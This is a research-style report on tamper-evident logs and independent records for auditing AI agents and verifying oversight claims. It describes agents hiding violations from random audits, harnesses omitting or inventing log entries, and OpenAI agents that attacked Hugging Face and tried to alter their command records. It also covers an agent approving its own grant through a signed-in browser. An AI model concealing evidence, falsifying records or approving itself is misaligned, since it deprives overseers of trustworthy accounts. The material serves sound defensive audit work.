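In security, nonrepudiation traditionally means that someone cannot later deny having sent or received a message. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, extend the idea to agents. The first step is to designate the kinds of action that the log must account for, such as tool calls and file writes. Each such action must have an entry that fixes which agent acted, with what inputs and outputs, and at what point in the session. After the session, nobody, including the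 agent and its operator, can do any of the following without a verifier finding the altered entry:

- deny that the action took place or that this agent performed it (existence)
- claim different inputs or outputs (content)
- claim that it happened at a different point (order)

Keita and Homan add that a designated action must be unable to take effect until its log entry exists. Telling the agent to log its own actions does not meet this requirement. The requirement would help with the repeated Norwood payment that never reached the log, because the harness would have to log each attempt before sending it.

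If the harness logs a payment before sending it, the entry does not prove that the payment succeeded, because the software might crash between the two steps. The harness also has to log the bank's reply later, since there is no reply yet when it writes the first entry.

Keita and Homan's software, K-Veritas, uses an outside service that holds the private key and receives only hashes. The service signs an opening record that lists the designated actions, the software chains the entries, and the service signs the final hash. This last signature is like the copy taken after entry 5. Someone who controlled the computer during the session could rewrite the chain before the service signed the final hash. Keita and Homan acknowledge that such software cannot withstand an attacker who controls the operating system, and that anyone who stole the service's key could sign false records.

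The record's contents also depend on which actions are designated. *OmniEye* (2026), a system for reviewing police body-camera footage, designates the agent's answers, its citations and each time it looks at a clip again. In the invoice case, a company that designated only payments could have a valid record that omits the change to Norwood's account number.

### halo-record

halo-record is a free Python package that records an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals in a hash chain. It converts each record to RFC 8785 canonical form and hashes it with SHA-256, so anyone can check the chain without a key. Brian Kuan, who wrote the package, said in Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (August 2026) that vendors adopt it because it "closes deals" with customers who ask what an agent did with their data. Most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

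The documentation openly states that an operator can delete a bad day's records from the five-entry log and reseal the chain. Its remedy is a witness that periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. If the vendor runs the witness, customers have little reason to trust it. Kuan hopes to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service, which would also have to earn customers' trust.

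*halo-record* calls the result of the witness check a "completeness verdict", which overstates what the check shows. The witness has only counts and hashes of existing records, so it can detect a deletion made after its last copy, but not an operator's failure to write a record in the first place, which the documentation warns about. For Claude Code, the package uses a hook that runs after each tool call, so a crash after the call but before the record is written could leave an action without a record. Keita and Homan's rule is meant to prevent this.

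### Anchoring a log in a public ledger

A blockchain can replace an agreed witness. Many computers maintain it jointly, so no single company can easily rewrite it. The log's owner publishes a hash, called an anchor, on the blockchain and keeps the log private.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) groups an agent's events into batches, builds a tree for each batch and chains the roots together, so a missing batch breaks the sequence. Only the chained root goes on the blockchain. With 100 events per batch, anchoring 100,000 events cost $2.30. In tests, the system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and forked history, which is roughly what the mathematics guarantees for events the recorder has captured.

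The five entries for invoice 1047 would have no anchor until another 95 events filled the batch. An attacker who took over the computer before then could change them, unless a copy existed elsewhere. Smaller batches shorten this period but cost more.

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue for blockchains only in disputes where the parties never agreed on a neutral third party. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and note that a timestamping authority or public log may be cheaper and simpler if a company and its auditor have agreed on one beforehand. A blockchain therefore seems unnecessary for a company that pays suppliers through its own agent.

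An anchor also does not preserve the log. If the company loses the entries or refuses to release them, the public hash shows only that something existed. Kuan told Help Net Security that after an AI-run intrusion in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company could retrieve only some of the agent's logs.

Brömme (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for approvals, tool calls and messages between agents in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, but does not test it. Brömme warns that the order of anchors may reflect transaction fees or network delays, so the company must number its own events. A compromised logging system could also suppress the real event and anchor a harmless substitute.

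### What to record before sealing

A seal cannot restore information that the harness left out. For the amount on invoice 1047, the choice of what to store has these effects:

| What the log holds | What an auditor can establish later |
|---|---|
| All the arguments, including 82000 | The amount in the entry |
| A hash of the arguments | Whether a copy from another source matches |
| "Payment made", with the arguments removed | That the log records a payment |

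Hashing a payment's arguments may not keep them secret. Someone who knows the payee and invoice number can hash them with every possible amount up to $1 million, about 100 million values, and find the one that matches within minutes. Adding a long random value to the arguments before hashing prevents this, but the company then has to keep that value for the auditor.

Redacting a log entry before it is sealed removes the content permanently, and redacting it afterwards breaks the hash. Help Net Security reports that halo-record removes secrets by looking for common formats, so it could miss a secret in an unusual format and seal it into the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead keep the full content encrypted separately and put only its hash in the chain. A company using this design can, for example, give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand. But if a court orders the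 company to hand over the key for a whole batch, the recipient can read everything in that batch.

Entries also need shared identifiers. If the manager approves two Norwood payments on the same morning, an auditor needs an approval number in each payment entry to match each payment to its approval. When one agent delegates work to another, Bindschaedler and colleagues have the second agent's log include the hash of the first agent's request. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping such records coherent.

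The two sources disagree about whether to log the model's reasoning. The Singapore document recommends logging it, including plans the agent rejected, because it helps people reconstruct decisions. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out, partly for privacy and partly because model providers may forbid logging it. They store the text of the approval prompt separately from the command that ran. For invoice 1047, an auditor could then see "$1.00" next to 82000, provided the recorder copied the text from the manager's screen rather than regenerating it from the tool call.

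### Who can write to the log and who can sign it

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep their logs in plain JSON files that malicious tools or add-on skills can overwrite, so it matters who can write to the log. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a design that keeps both the log and the signing key outside the tools the agent can call.

*InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for communication between agents, likewise gives the signing key to a protected core program. The paper argues that a valid signature therefore shows that the named agent performed the recorded action, unless someone has compromised that program. This claim is too strong, because a correctly signed record can still be wrong. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) gives the example of an operator who swaps the model for a cheaper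 one or switches off a safety filter.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) ranks logs on a four-step scale: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only two of the approaches it surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection, so the third step would be an improvement for most. But the scale doesn't account for who holds the key or whether anyone outside has a copy. A log that the harness signs with its own key could reach the top step, even though whoever controls the harness can rewrite the log and sign it again. An unsigned hash chain would rank lower, but it would protect the customer better if its head were sent to them every hour.

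## Checking an agent's log against an independent record

The harness writes every entry in the hash chain, even if a customer receives the chain's head every hour. To check whether those entries are true and complete, the customer needs a second record of the same run from a program the harness does not control. In a study first released in September 2026 and since extended, Dai and colleagues built such a record for coding agents and measured how much it reveals.

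### Sixteen frameworks and one ordinary fault

They began by auditing the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a log that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. They found none. Thirteen frameworks kept nothing of the kind. The other three wrote their own append-only logs, and one of these also computed its own checksum. The audit left out Claude Code because its source is not public.

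A language model did the audit and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from a second company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no such log. People rechecked some of the audit's other findings but not this one, so both models could have overlooked a feature, though this seems unlikely.

The independent record also showed that SWE-agent does not log the replies it refuses, a fault that nobody had planted. With GPT-5.5 as the model, 37 of 412 tool calls were missing from the logs, affecting 19 of 28 runs. Of the missing calls, 21 came from replies with several calls, 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent rejects, and two had no clear explanation.

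SWE-agent had refused the other 35 calls, so those gaps hid what the model had tried to do but no changes to files. The gaps would still matter if the model had tried to delete something.

The fault appeared more often with some models than others. By a slightly narrower count, SWE-agent wrote 4 misleading logs in 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 with GPT-5.5. A company that tests its logging with one model could therefore start getting misleading logs after switching to another, even if it doesn't change the harness. However, Dai and colleagues judged that only 33 of 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses would mislead a reader, and 31 of those were SWE-agent's.

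### A hash chain over 28 false logs

One test of what a seal adds used another harness, aider, which was given a hash chain over its own log and made to write false logs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a statement the model never wrote, saying that the agent had rerun all the tests and every one had passed. All 28 logs passed the hash chain check.

This result mostly demonstrates a consequence of how a hash chain works. Comparing the log with the independent record exposed the falsehood in all 28 cases.

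### How well models and people read a log

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could find such problems without a second record. They ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated faults from real incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of software problems. No run lasted more than seven minutes.

Three models then read the logs of 140 runs by Claude Sonnet 5. They also received the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code, neither of which the harness had written. They had to name the fault in the software and quote their evidence. In a separate exercise, they read altered and unaltered copies of 115 logs. Panels of people did parts of the same work and decided by majority.

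| Reader | Named the fault | Evidence called corroborated | Evidence actually corroborated | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| People | 11 of 14 runs | not measured | not measured | 37% | 10% |

The logs were useful for finding the fault, since no model identified it in more than 17% of runs when given only the final code.

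The models were much worse at judging their evidence. Here, "corroborated" means that a quoted passage is something other than the agent's own words. If the agent writes "All checks pass", quoting the test output corroborates the claim, but quoting the claim itself doesn't. This standard is generous, because the harness also saved the test output and could have changed it. Even so, the models overrated their evidence by 18 to 55 percentage points. Anyone who asks a model how well the evidence supports an account of a run should therefore expect an overconfident answer.

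In the last two columns, Gemini flagged far more altered logs than Claude, but it also flagged two in five unaltered logs. For both models, the rates for altered and unaltered logs differ by about 44 percentage points, so the main difference is that Gemini was more likely to call any log altered.

Even Claude's 5% false-alarm rate would be a problem if altered logs were rare. If one log in a hundred were altered, only about one alarm in eleven would be correct.

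These rates are for careful forgeries. The researchers improved their alteration script over five rounds, until Claude could no longer reliably pick out the altered copy when shown both versions side by side. It chose correctly 84% of the time at the start and 58% at the end. Readers would probably catch cruder changes more often.

Missing replies were especially hard to notice. When asked directly whether the aider logs were faithful, Claude flagged 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply as unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest logs. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 and 11 of 14 honest logs. The invented statement about the tests was easier to notice. Claude flagged all 14 logs that contained it, and DeepSeek flagged 11. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude repeated the statement as the agent's own report all 14 times.

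Adding another reader does not solve the problem if both readers depend on the same log. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) considers an agent that matches invoices against purchase orders and delivery records. An internal audit team repeats the matching with a second agent from the same model family, using the provider's logs. On the paper's scale, this audit gets the lowest grade for independence, the same as an agent reviewing itself. The paper bases this assessment on the audit's design, not on an experiment.

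### Two accounts of one run

A harness can leave events out of its log, but it cannot work without calling the model and acting on the computer. Dai and colleagues therefore recorded activity at both points. A proxy, a program that all model traffic has to pass through, stores every request and reply. Other software records every process that starts and every file that changes. A third program copies the log while the harness is writing it, so that later edits can be detected.

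In the strictest tests, the harness could not write to the independent record, and its only route to the network was through the proxy.

A program then divides both accounts into small units, such as one message, the arguments of one tool call or one tool's output. It compares them in both directions. Suppose the units are:

```
Independent record:  {a, b, c, d}
Log:                 {c, d, x}

In the record but not the log:  {a, b}   omitted
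In the log but not the record:  {x}      added
```

For invoice 1047, *a* could be the change to Norwood's bank account number, *b* a tool call that the harness refused, *c* the agent's reading of the invoice and *d* the payment request. The extra item, *x*, could be a purchase order check that never took place. Someone who tested only whether each log entry was genuine would find *x* but miss *a* and *b*. If the harness rewrote *c*, the original would appear as an omission and the new version as an addition.

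A set comparison ignores repeated entries, which would be a serious weakness for payments. If the harness sent two identical requests to pay Norwood and logged one, that single entry would match both. A similar problem arose in an early test, when the search for omissions missed 14 changes to material that the independent record held. In 12 of them, the log contained a second copy of the same text. A payment system would need to count entries as well as match them.

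Some differences are harmless. For example, a harness can shorten a long file before storing it or add its own error messages. The comparison therefore needs a few lines of rules for each log format and a list of exemptions. Without the exemptions, it found differences in 227 of the 365 unaltered logs, although only 33 of those logs were misleading. Whether the method is practical therefore depends largely on which differences are exempted.

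### How many alterations the comparison found

The two main tests used logs from runs with other companies' models. In each altered log, a script had removed, changed or added one unit. The program read one log at a time, as an auditor would, without seeing the unaltered version.

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro runs | GPT-5.5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Removed units found | 43 of 44 | 29 of 30 |
| Changed units found | 28 of 28 | 16 of 17 |
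| Added units found | 38 of 43 | 19 of 19 |
| All alterations found | 109 of 115 | 64 of 66 |
| Unaltered logs wrongly flagged | 1 of 115 (37 with the original exemptions) | 0 of 84 |

The false-alarm rate in the DeepSeek test is hard to interpret. With only the exemptions that Dai and colleagues had named in advance, the program wrongly flagged 37 unaltered logs. Most of these false alarms had the same harmless cause. The proxy never sees the last tool output of a run, because that output never goes back to the model. The researchers had exempted this output for one harness and extended the exemption to two others after reading the logs. This reduced the count to 1, but a rule written after seeing the data will fit those data.

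The GPT-5.5 test is better evidence because every rule was fixed before the first run. The program wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs, though a sample of that size is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. It correctly reported missing units in 15 of the 84, where SWE-agent had left out tool calls.

A program with very loose rules would also raise no false alarms. To rule this out, the researchers compared each of 199 unaltered logs with the independent record of a run on a different task, and the program flagged all of them.

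They later applied the same rules to two more harnesses, cline and opencode, with GPT-5.5. The program found 52 of 56 alterations. It reported no false additions or changes in 56 unaltered logs, but it did report omissions in 6 unaltered cline logs, where cline had stored long files in shortened form. These differences were real but harmless, and a person would have to sort them from the serious ones. The total of 52 depends on a correction to the scoring, because the planned script could not read opencode's format properly and would have given 47.

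In a harder test, a model with full access to the rules tried to add one false unit to each of 100 logs. The original rules stopped all 65 attempts that used new text but none of the 35 that reused genuine text from the run. The researchers then tightened the rule on repeated text, and the new version stopped all 50 attempts in a second round. However, it also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered cline logs, while the original had flagged none.

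### What the comparison cannot see

The comparison can find differences only in material that the recorders captured. In the GPT-5.5 test, it missed only one changed unit, a final tool output in which "FAILED" had become "PASSED". The process monitor had the program's exit code (a number that indicates success or failure) but not the text. The search for additions also ignores the prompts in a log, because no outside party recorded them separately.

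A harness could also send the model the same false information that it writes in the log. The proxy would then record that information as genuine traffic, and its record would match the log. Dai and colleagues tested this case by replacing failed test results with passing ones before either the model or the log received them. Of their 14 runs, 11 had a failed result to replace. The exit codes exposed the replacement in all 11, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs. This is a good reason to record processes as well as model traffic.

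The operator who runs the recorders could also rewrite the independent record. The company that provides the model may have its own copy of the traffic, which the operator cannot change. For the GPT-5.5 test, the researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and each matched the independent record byte for byte. In the later runs with cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. These also matched, but the other 158 had no outside copy.

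All these experiments used short programming tasks, and in the strictest tests the harness could reach nothing on the network except the model. An accounts agent also has to reach the bank, so the company would need a third recorder on that connection. That recorder would capture the request for $82,000 and the bank's reply, but not the "$1.00" shown on the manager's screen.

### Receipts signed by the receiving service

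The bank is also a party to the payment, and the harness does not control it. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that services like this sign receipts for the agent actions they receive. In the system, called Sello, a payment would work as follows:

1. The agent has an access token that contains the company's public encryption key. The token's issuer has signed it, so the agent cannot substitute another key.
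2. The agent sends the token to the bank with its payment request.
3. The bank makes or refuses the payment and writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and the response.
4. The bank encrypts the receipt for the company, signs it with the bank's own key and submits it to a public append-only log.
5. The company searches the public log for receipts linked to the token, checks and decrypts them, and compares them with the harness's log.

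If the harness sent the Norwood payment twice and logged it once, the company would find two receipts and one log entry. However, to guard against a service reissuing an old receipt, Figuera's rules count receipts as one event if they have the same service, token, type of action, hashes and time to the nearest second. Two identical payments within one second would therefore count as one event, unless the bank's responses differed, for instance by including separate transaction numbers.

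Like Toraman's receipts, Sello's normally contain a hash of the request instead of the amount. If the harness had logged $1.00, the company would see that the log entry did not match the receipt, but it would not see the actual amount, $82,000, unless the bank had included it in an optional field.

Receipts and a local independent record cover different events:

| Event | Record of model traffic and local processes | Receipt from the bank |
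|---|---|---|
| Harness refuses a tool call and does not log it | Shows the call | None, because nothing reached the bank |
| Agent deletes a local file | Shows the deletion | None |
| Harness sends a payment twice | Shows both only if it also covers the bank connection | Two receipts |
| Operator changes the harness's log afterwards | Shows the change if the operator leaves the record alone | Unchanged |
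| Manager sees the wrong amount | Nothing | Nothing |

A valid receipt can still be false if the bank colludes with the operator. The set of receipts can also be incomplete, because whoever runs the public log could return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten would pass every check. Figuera suggests an owner could download the whole log or have services publish to several logs. The current software finds receipts but does not prove it has found them all.

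Receipts take little computing time. Creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop and checking one took about 0.28, not counting the time to send it to a public log. Each receipt is 467 bytes. The main obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera put adoption in 2026 at zero.

Even without signed receipts, the service that receives an agent's requests sometimes has the first evidence of a problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* reports that on July 16 Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into its systems that month, and that OpenAI connected its agents to the incident on July 20. But services don't always learn of a problem quickly. An OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government portal on June 18, and nobody notified Services Australia, the agency concerned, until September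 10.

### When audits deter an agent that can hide evidence

A company may compare only a random sample of runs and rely on penalties to discourage misconduct in the rest. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives the usual calculation. Let *G* be the gain from cheating, *R* the loss if caught and *p* the chance of getting caught. For someone who cares only about the average result, cheating doesn't pay if:

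p ≥ G / (G + R)

To deter cheating with a 10% chance of getting caught, the loss from being caught must be at least nine times the gain from cheating. With a 5% chance, it must be at least 19 times the gain. In principle, a large enough loss allows very rare audits. This calculation no longer holds if the cheater can secretly repeat the random draw until it misses the bad item. With five hidden attempts at a 10% rate, the loss would have to be 99,999 times the gain. A sample also cannot contain an item that the company never recorded.

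Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, ask what happens if the agent can also hide what it did. In their economic model, an agent chooses between an authorized and an unauthorized action, and decides how much effort to spend on concealing the second. A developer writes the agent's training objective and can therefore set penalties far higher than a court could impose on a person. They find that rare random audits can then deter every type of agent under three conditions:

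- the evidence survives the agent's attempts to conceal it
- the agent cannot learn before acting whether it will face an audit
- the penalty can exceed the loss of the reward for the task

The first condition is the one an independent record could help meet. Suppose an agent gains 10 from a violation and loses 2 by erasing all the evidence. Its net gain is 8 however large the penalty is, even if the company audits every run, because the audits find nothing. The company then has to protect the evidence, make concealment harder, or reduce what the agent gains from the violation.

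More auditing can lower the share of violations that a company catches. Suppose a violation gains the agent 10 points, and getting caught takes away that gain and another 10 points. Hiding the violation uses up 3 points and leaves usable evidence in only one case in five. If the company audits 10% of runs, hiding reduces the agent's expected loss by 1.6 points, which is less than the 3 points it uses up, so the agent doesn't hide and the company catches 10% of violations. If the company audits 30%, hiding reduces the expected loss by 4.8 points, so the agent hides its violations and the company catches only 6% of them. Someone who looks only at the number of cases caught might think that behavior had improved.

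The need to keep audits secret also limits how rare they can be. If the agent can spend resources to find out whether an audit is coming, audits must happen at some minimum rate, however severe the penalty. Rare audits with severe penalties give the agent the most reason to find out.

Gans and Holden apply the model to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Most of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved. The grader gave credit only for a correct answer, so an agent that stopped honestly got nothing. The worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which would only take away that credit, so such an agent had nothing to lose by cheating. Some agents tried to make their command records show different actions, but the evidence of the main violation survived. On this account, the failures were a penalty that was too small and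 a grader that was fixed in advance, which made it worth learning about. Giving credit for stopping would have reduced the incentive to cheat.

The model is theoretical, and the incident illustrates it but doesn't test it. The model assumes that an agent weighs gains and penalties correctly, and Gans and Holden acknowledge that a penalty on paper may not change what an AI agent prefers to do. Penalties also do nothing about ordinary faults, such as SWE-agent's missing tool calls, which came from how its programmers wrote it. Only a comparison with another record was likely to reveal the missing calls.

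### Cost, privacy and an honest operator

In the GPT-5.5 test, the data needed for an independent record took up 1.08 times as much space as the logs. The system as built used 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the copying program kept each version. The proxy added about one millisecond to a model call. The core of the system is about 230 lines of code, not counting the rules for each log format.

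Having models read the logs can cost far more than comparing them with an independent record. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used roughly $400,000 in API credits. That is about $300 for each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, though the total also covered a very large message board. But METR wanted to know why the agents acted as they did, which matching two records can't show. A comparison system's main expense is probably staff time, since someone has to update the rules when a harness changes its format and investigate the differences that remain.

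Privacy is a more serious drawback. A full copy of the model traffic includes every invoice, email and password that the agent sent to the model, so the company would have a second sensitive archive to protect. Sello's receipts reveal much less, because only the owner can decrypt them. But each has a public section that names the service that signed it and includes an identifier derived from the token, so anyone could count how many times the holder of one token had dealt with a particular bank. The provider's copy also reduces privacy, because it exists only if the company lets the provider store its conversations.

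Whether the operator must be honest depends on who relies on the record. A company that runs both the harness and the recorders can use them to find faults in its own software or misconduct by its agents. Its customers have less protection, because the company could remove an event from both the log and the independent record. Dai and colleagues use a public service to timestamp the latest entry in the independent record, but a timestamp does not show that the record was complete.

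The provider's copies help only if an auditor can get a full set. The researchers retrieved each copy using the call's identifier. If an auditor had to get those identifiers from the operator, the auditor would miss any call that the operator had left out. The auditor would also need the provider's count of calls, perhaps from its bills.

For payments, a company can start with its bank statement, which it already has and which the harness cannot edit. The statement would show a second $82,000 payment to Norwood. Comparing the destination account with the one on an earlier, trusted invoice would show that the account number had changed.

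## Which records can settle a claim about oversight

A bank statement can show whether a second payment left the account because that question is precise. Companies tend to describe their oversight of agents more loosely. Suppose a firm tells its clients that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. Even an auditor with all of the firm's logs could not check this sentence as it stands, because it leaves too much open:

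- "Approves" might mean a click in the agent's chat window or a permission that another system records.
- The approval might have to come before the email, or a weekly review might be enough.
- One approval might cover a single email or a batch of ten.
- "External" might or might not include a subsidiary or an employee's private address.
- The sentence might describe last month or the whole time the firm has used the agent.

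The firm could also settle these questions after reading the logs, and choose the answers under which it passes.

### Turning the statement into an auditable claim

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies a policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the required records and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a decision. The auditor must be able to obtain the records, and all of this must be in place before anyone gives a verdict. The idea comes from assurance engagements, in which a practitioner checks a statement against set criteria. Before accepting an engagement, the practitioner asks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test because it specifies neither criteria nor evidence.

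For the email statement, Zhao fills in a worksheet for an imaginary firm:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: each email with an attachment that leaves the firm must fall within a grant that names its recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out. |
| Actions and period | Emails with an attachment that the agent sent to external addresses, March 1–31, 2026 |
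| Records and writers | Agent log (the agent); grant log (the authorization server, which issues grants); delivery log (the mail gateway that every external email must pass) |
| Decision rule | The three verdicts below |

The new claim is narrower than the old sentence. It leaves out emails without attachments, so the agent could paste a confidential document into the body of a message without breaking P-7. It also accepts batch approvals, since one grant may list several documents for the same recipient. Clients who read only the old sentence would overestimate what a successful audit established, so the firm should publish the new claim.

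An audit can end in one of three verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one covered email violated the policy. If the violation is an absence, such as a missing grant, the record that should hold the grant must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records captured every covered email, and each one met the policy.
- **Undecidable:** neither of these applies. The auditor names the missing record.

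### A month of email in five states of evidence

Zhao made up the case as a teaching example and did not run an agent. The imaginary agent is allowed to read one folder, summarize it and email documents from it.

Suppose the auditor first gets only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step and lets the agent email any domain, although the task involves only one outside lawyer. The auditor has found an unnecessarily broad permission but can't settle the claim about March, because a configuration contains no emails.

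With the three logs, the auditor can check individual emails. For one of them, tx-19, the logs agree:

| Time on March 4 | Writer | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Authorization server | The user Alvarez approved grant g-5531 for this recipient and attachment hash |
| 10:02:14 | Agent | Email tx-19 under grant g-5531 |
| 10:02:15 | Mail gateway | Delivery to the same recipient, with a matching hash |

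This email met P-7. The gateway computed the hash itself, so the agent could not have swapped the attachment unnoticed. Proving the claim about March still requires a similar match for every other delivery.

On March 6, the gateway recorded the delivery of email tx-23 to press@example.net. The agent log has a confirmation from the agent's own chat interface under Alvarez's account, but the entry doesn't identify a grant. If the authorization server's log is complete for the period in which someone could have approved a grant, and contains none for this email, then tx-23 contradicts the oversight claim. Even then, the records wouldn't show that Alvarez objected to the email, only that the interface logged a confirmation and that no grant existed.

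For email tx-31, the agent log contains no reference to a grant and no identifier linking it to entries in other logs. The authorization server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. A grant may have existed, so the email is undecidable, and it would be wrong to call it a violation. Zhao treats the lost log as a separate finding about the firm's record-keeping. Under this approach, a firm that expects a violation is better off losing the log. A client could reduce that incentive by making a complete grant log a separate requirement.

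The longer grants last, the more transactions an hour missing from the server's log can make undecidable. If people at the firm could approve a grant up to a week ahead, a gap anywhere in the week before March 6 would have made tx-23 undecidable too. A saved copy of the signed grant would probably have settled tx-31, because an auditor can verify the server's signature without the log.

In the last state, the agent log's hash chain and signature both verify, but the log has only three external emails with attachments, while the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. No grant matches the email, but P-7 covers only what the agent sent, so whether the email complied with P-7 is undecidable until another record identifies the sender.

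Zhao's worksheet suggests that the agent log a shared identifier with every email, that the gateway record which program sent it, and that another party hold a checkpoint of the agent log. The most useful repair is probably to have the gateway check for a grant before delivering anything, which would have stopped tx-23 instead of documenting it.

### Two histories that leave the same log

Zhao compares two possible versions of the same month to explain why some verdicts cannot be reached. In both, the agent sends emails *a* and *b* with valid grants. In one, it also sends *c* without a grant and leaves *c* out of its log.

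| | Emails sent | Agent log | Gateway log | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History 1 | a, b | a, b | a, b | True |
| History 2 | a, b, c | a, b | a, b, c | False |

The argument then takes four steps:

1. An auditor who reads only the agent log sees the same entries in both histories.
2. A decision rule that depends only on those entries must give the same verdict in both.
3. "Supported" would be wrong in History 2, and "contradicted" would be wrong in History 1.
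4. A rule that never gives a wrong verdict must therefore return "undecidable".

Zhao calls a rule sound if it never wrongly returns "supported" or "contradicted". Soundness is a minimum, since a rule that always returned "undecidable" would be sound but useless. The auditor can tell the histories apart with the gateway log, which shows that *c* went out but not whether anyone approved it, so the auditor also needs the grant log.

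The proof assumes a simplified model in which the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave out an action but never logs one that did not happen. Independent writers accurately record what passes through them, and the audited party cannot change their records. The model also assumes that if an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the approval came from the account's owner.

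Each assumption can fail in practice. Dai and colleagues made a harness log events that never happened. Allowing false entries in the model would only add more possible histories, so claims that were impossible to support would remain so. The verdict on tx-23 would be weaker, however, because it relies on the agent's own entry to show that the agent sent that email, rather than a person using the same account.

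Whether a record is independent also depends on who is asking. In the imaginary firm, the identity team exports the grant log and the IT department exports the delivery log. Neither team runs the agent, so these logs may satisfy the firm's own management. But all three records come from the firm, so a client who suspects the firm itself would need something from outside it, such as the recipient's mail records.

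The assumption about accounts is risky when an agent operates a browser. If Alvarez stays signed in to the authorization server in a browser the agent can use, the agent might approve its own grant. The server would then record Alvarez's approval even though no person gave it.

### Three conditions for support

Zhao uses the same reasoning to derive three conditions. If any one fails, no sound rule can return "supported".

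To support a claim that every email an agent sent in a month was approved, the evidence must rule out unrecorded violations. If the agent could send an unapproved email without logging it, and no independent record would change, an auditor would see the same evidence whether the claim was true or false. A gateway that every email must pass through prevents this, because it would log the unapproved email. But if the agent could send from a webmail account in a browser, it could bypass the gateway, and the evidence could no longer support the claim.

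**Approval of the exact arguments.** If the policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment, independent records must show approval of both. If the grant names only the recipient, the same records would exist even if the person had approved a different attachment for that recipient. If only the agent's own interface records the approval, the same records could exist even if nobody had approved anything. Under the model, the audited party can't invent actions, but it can record false approvals.

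To settle a claim about oversight, a record must be complete as well as intact. If an agent sends an email without logging it, the signatures, hash chain and outside checkpoints all still verify, just as they would if it had sent no email.

These are minimum conditions, and meeting them does not guarantee support. An auditor also needs reason to believe that nothing can bypass the gateway.

The payment for invoice 1047 fails the test for approval. The harness recorded the manager's click, but that record doesn't include an amount. If a policy required a grant specifying the payee and amount, and a complete grant log contained no such grant for this payment, the payment would contradict a claim that managers approve every payment.

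A grant for $82,000 would meet the policy even if the authorization server's own page had a fault and displayed "$1.00". To cover that case, the company would have to add the displayed text to its policy and its list of required records.

### One exception and 3,000 matching entries

Suppose the agent log lists 3,000 emails in a month, and the auditor finds a valid grant for every one. The auditor still cannot settle the claim if the log could be missing an email. A thousand more entries with valid grants would not help, because the claim also covers any emails missing from the log.

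A single email sent without a grant contradicts the claim. If the gateway shows that the email was delivered, the agent's entry identifies the sender, and the complete grant log contains no matching approval, then the claim is false in every history that fits those records. Contradicting the claim therefore requires a complete record of grants, but supporting it also requires a complete record of emails.

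If the gateway log shows exactly 3,000 emails from the agent, and all of them match a grant, the verdict can change to "supported" because the total is known, not because of the number of good entries.

A firm with one violation in 3,000 gets the same verdict as a firm with 2,000. Zhao leaves out sampling and materiality (how large an error must be to matter), both of which a professional audit would consider. A firm could instead claim that at least 99% of its emails met the policy. A random sample of 300 deliveries with no violations would support that claim at about 95% confidence. The auditor would have to draw the sample from the gateway log, because a sample from the agent log would miss any email the agent didn't log.

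### Other common claims

Zhao applies the method to several other statements that companies make about agents:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "Every external action is logged." | Entries with details such as the recipient, matched in both directions with an independent record | Whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | Signatures and a checkpoint that another party holds, plus a comparison with an independent record | Whether tampering is impossible, and any event that no second record covers |
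| "The agent follows policy P." | The version of the policy in force, applied to the records of actions and approvals | Rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
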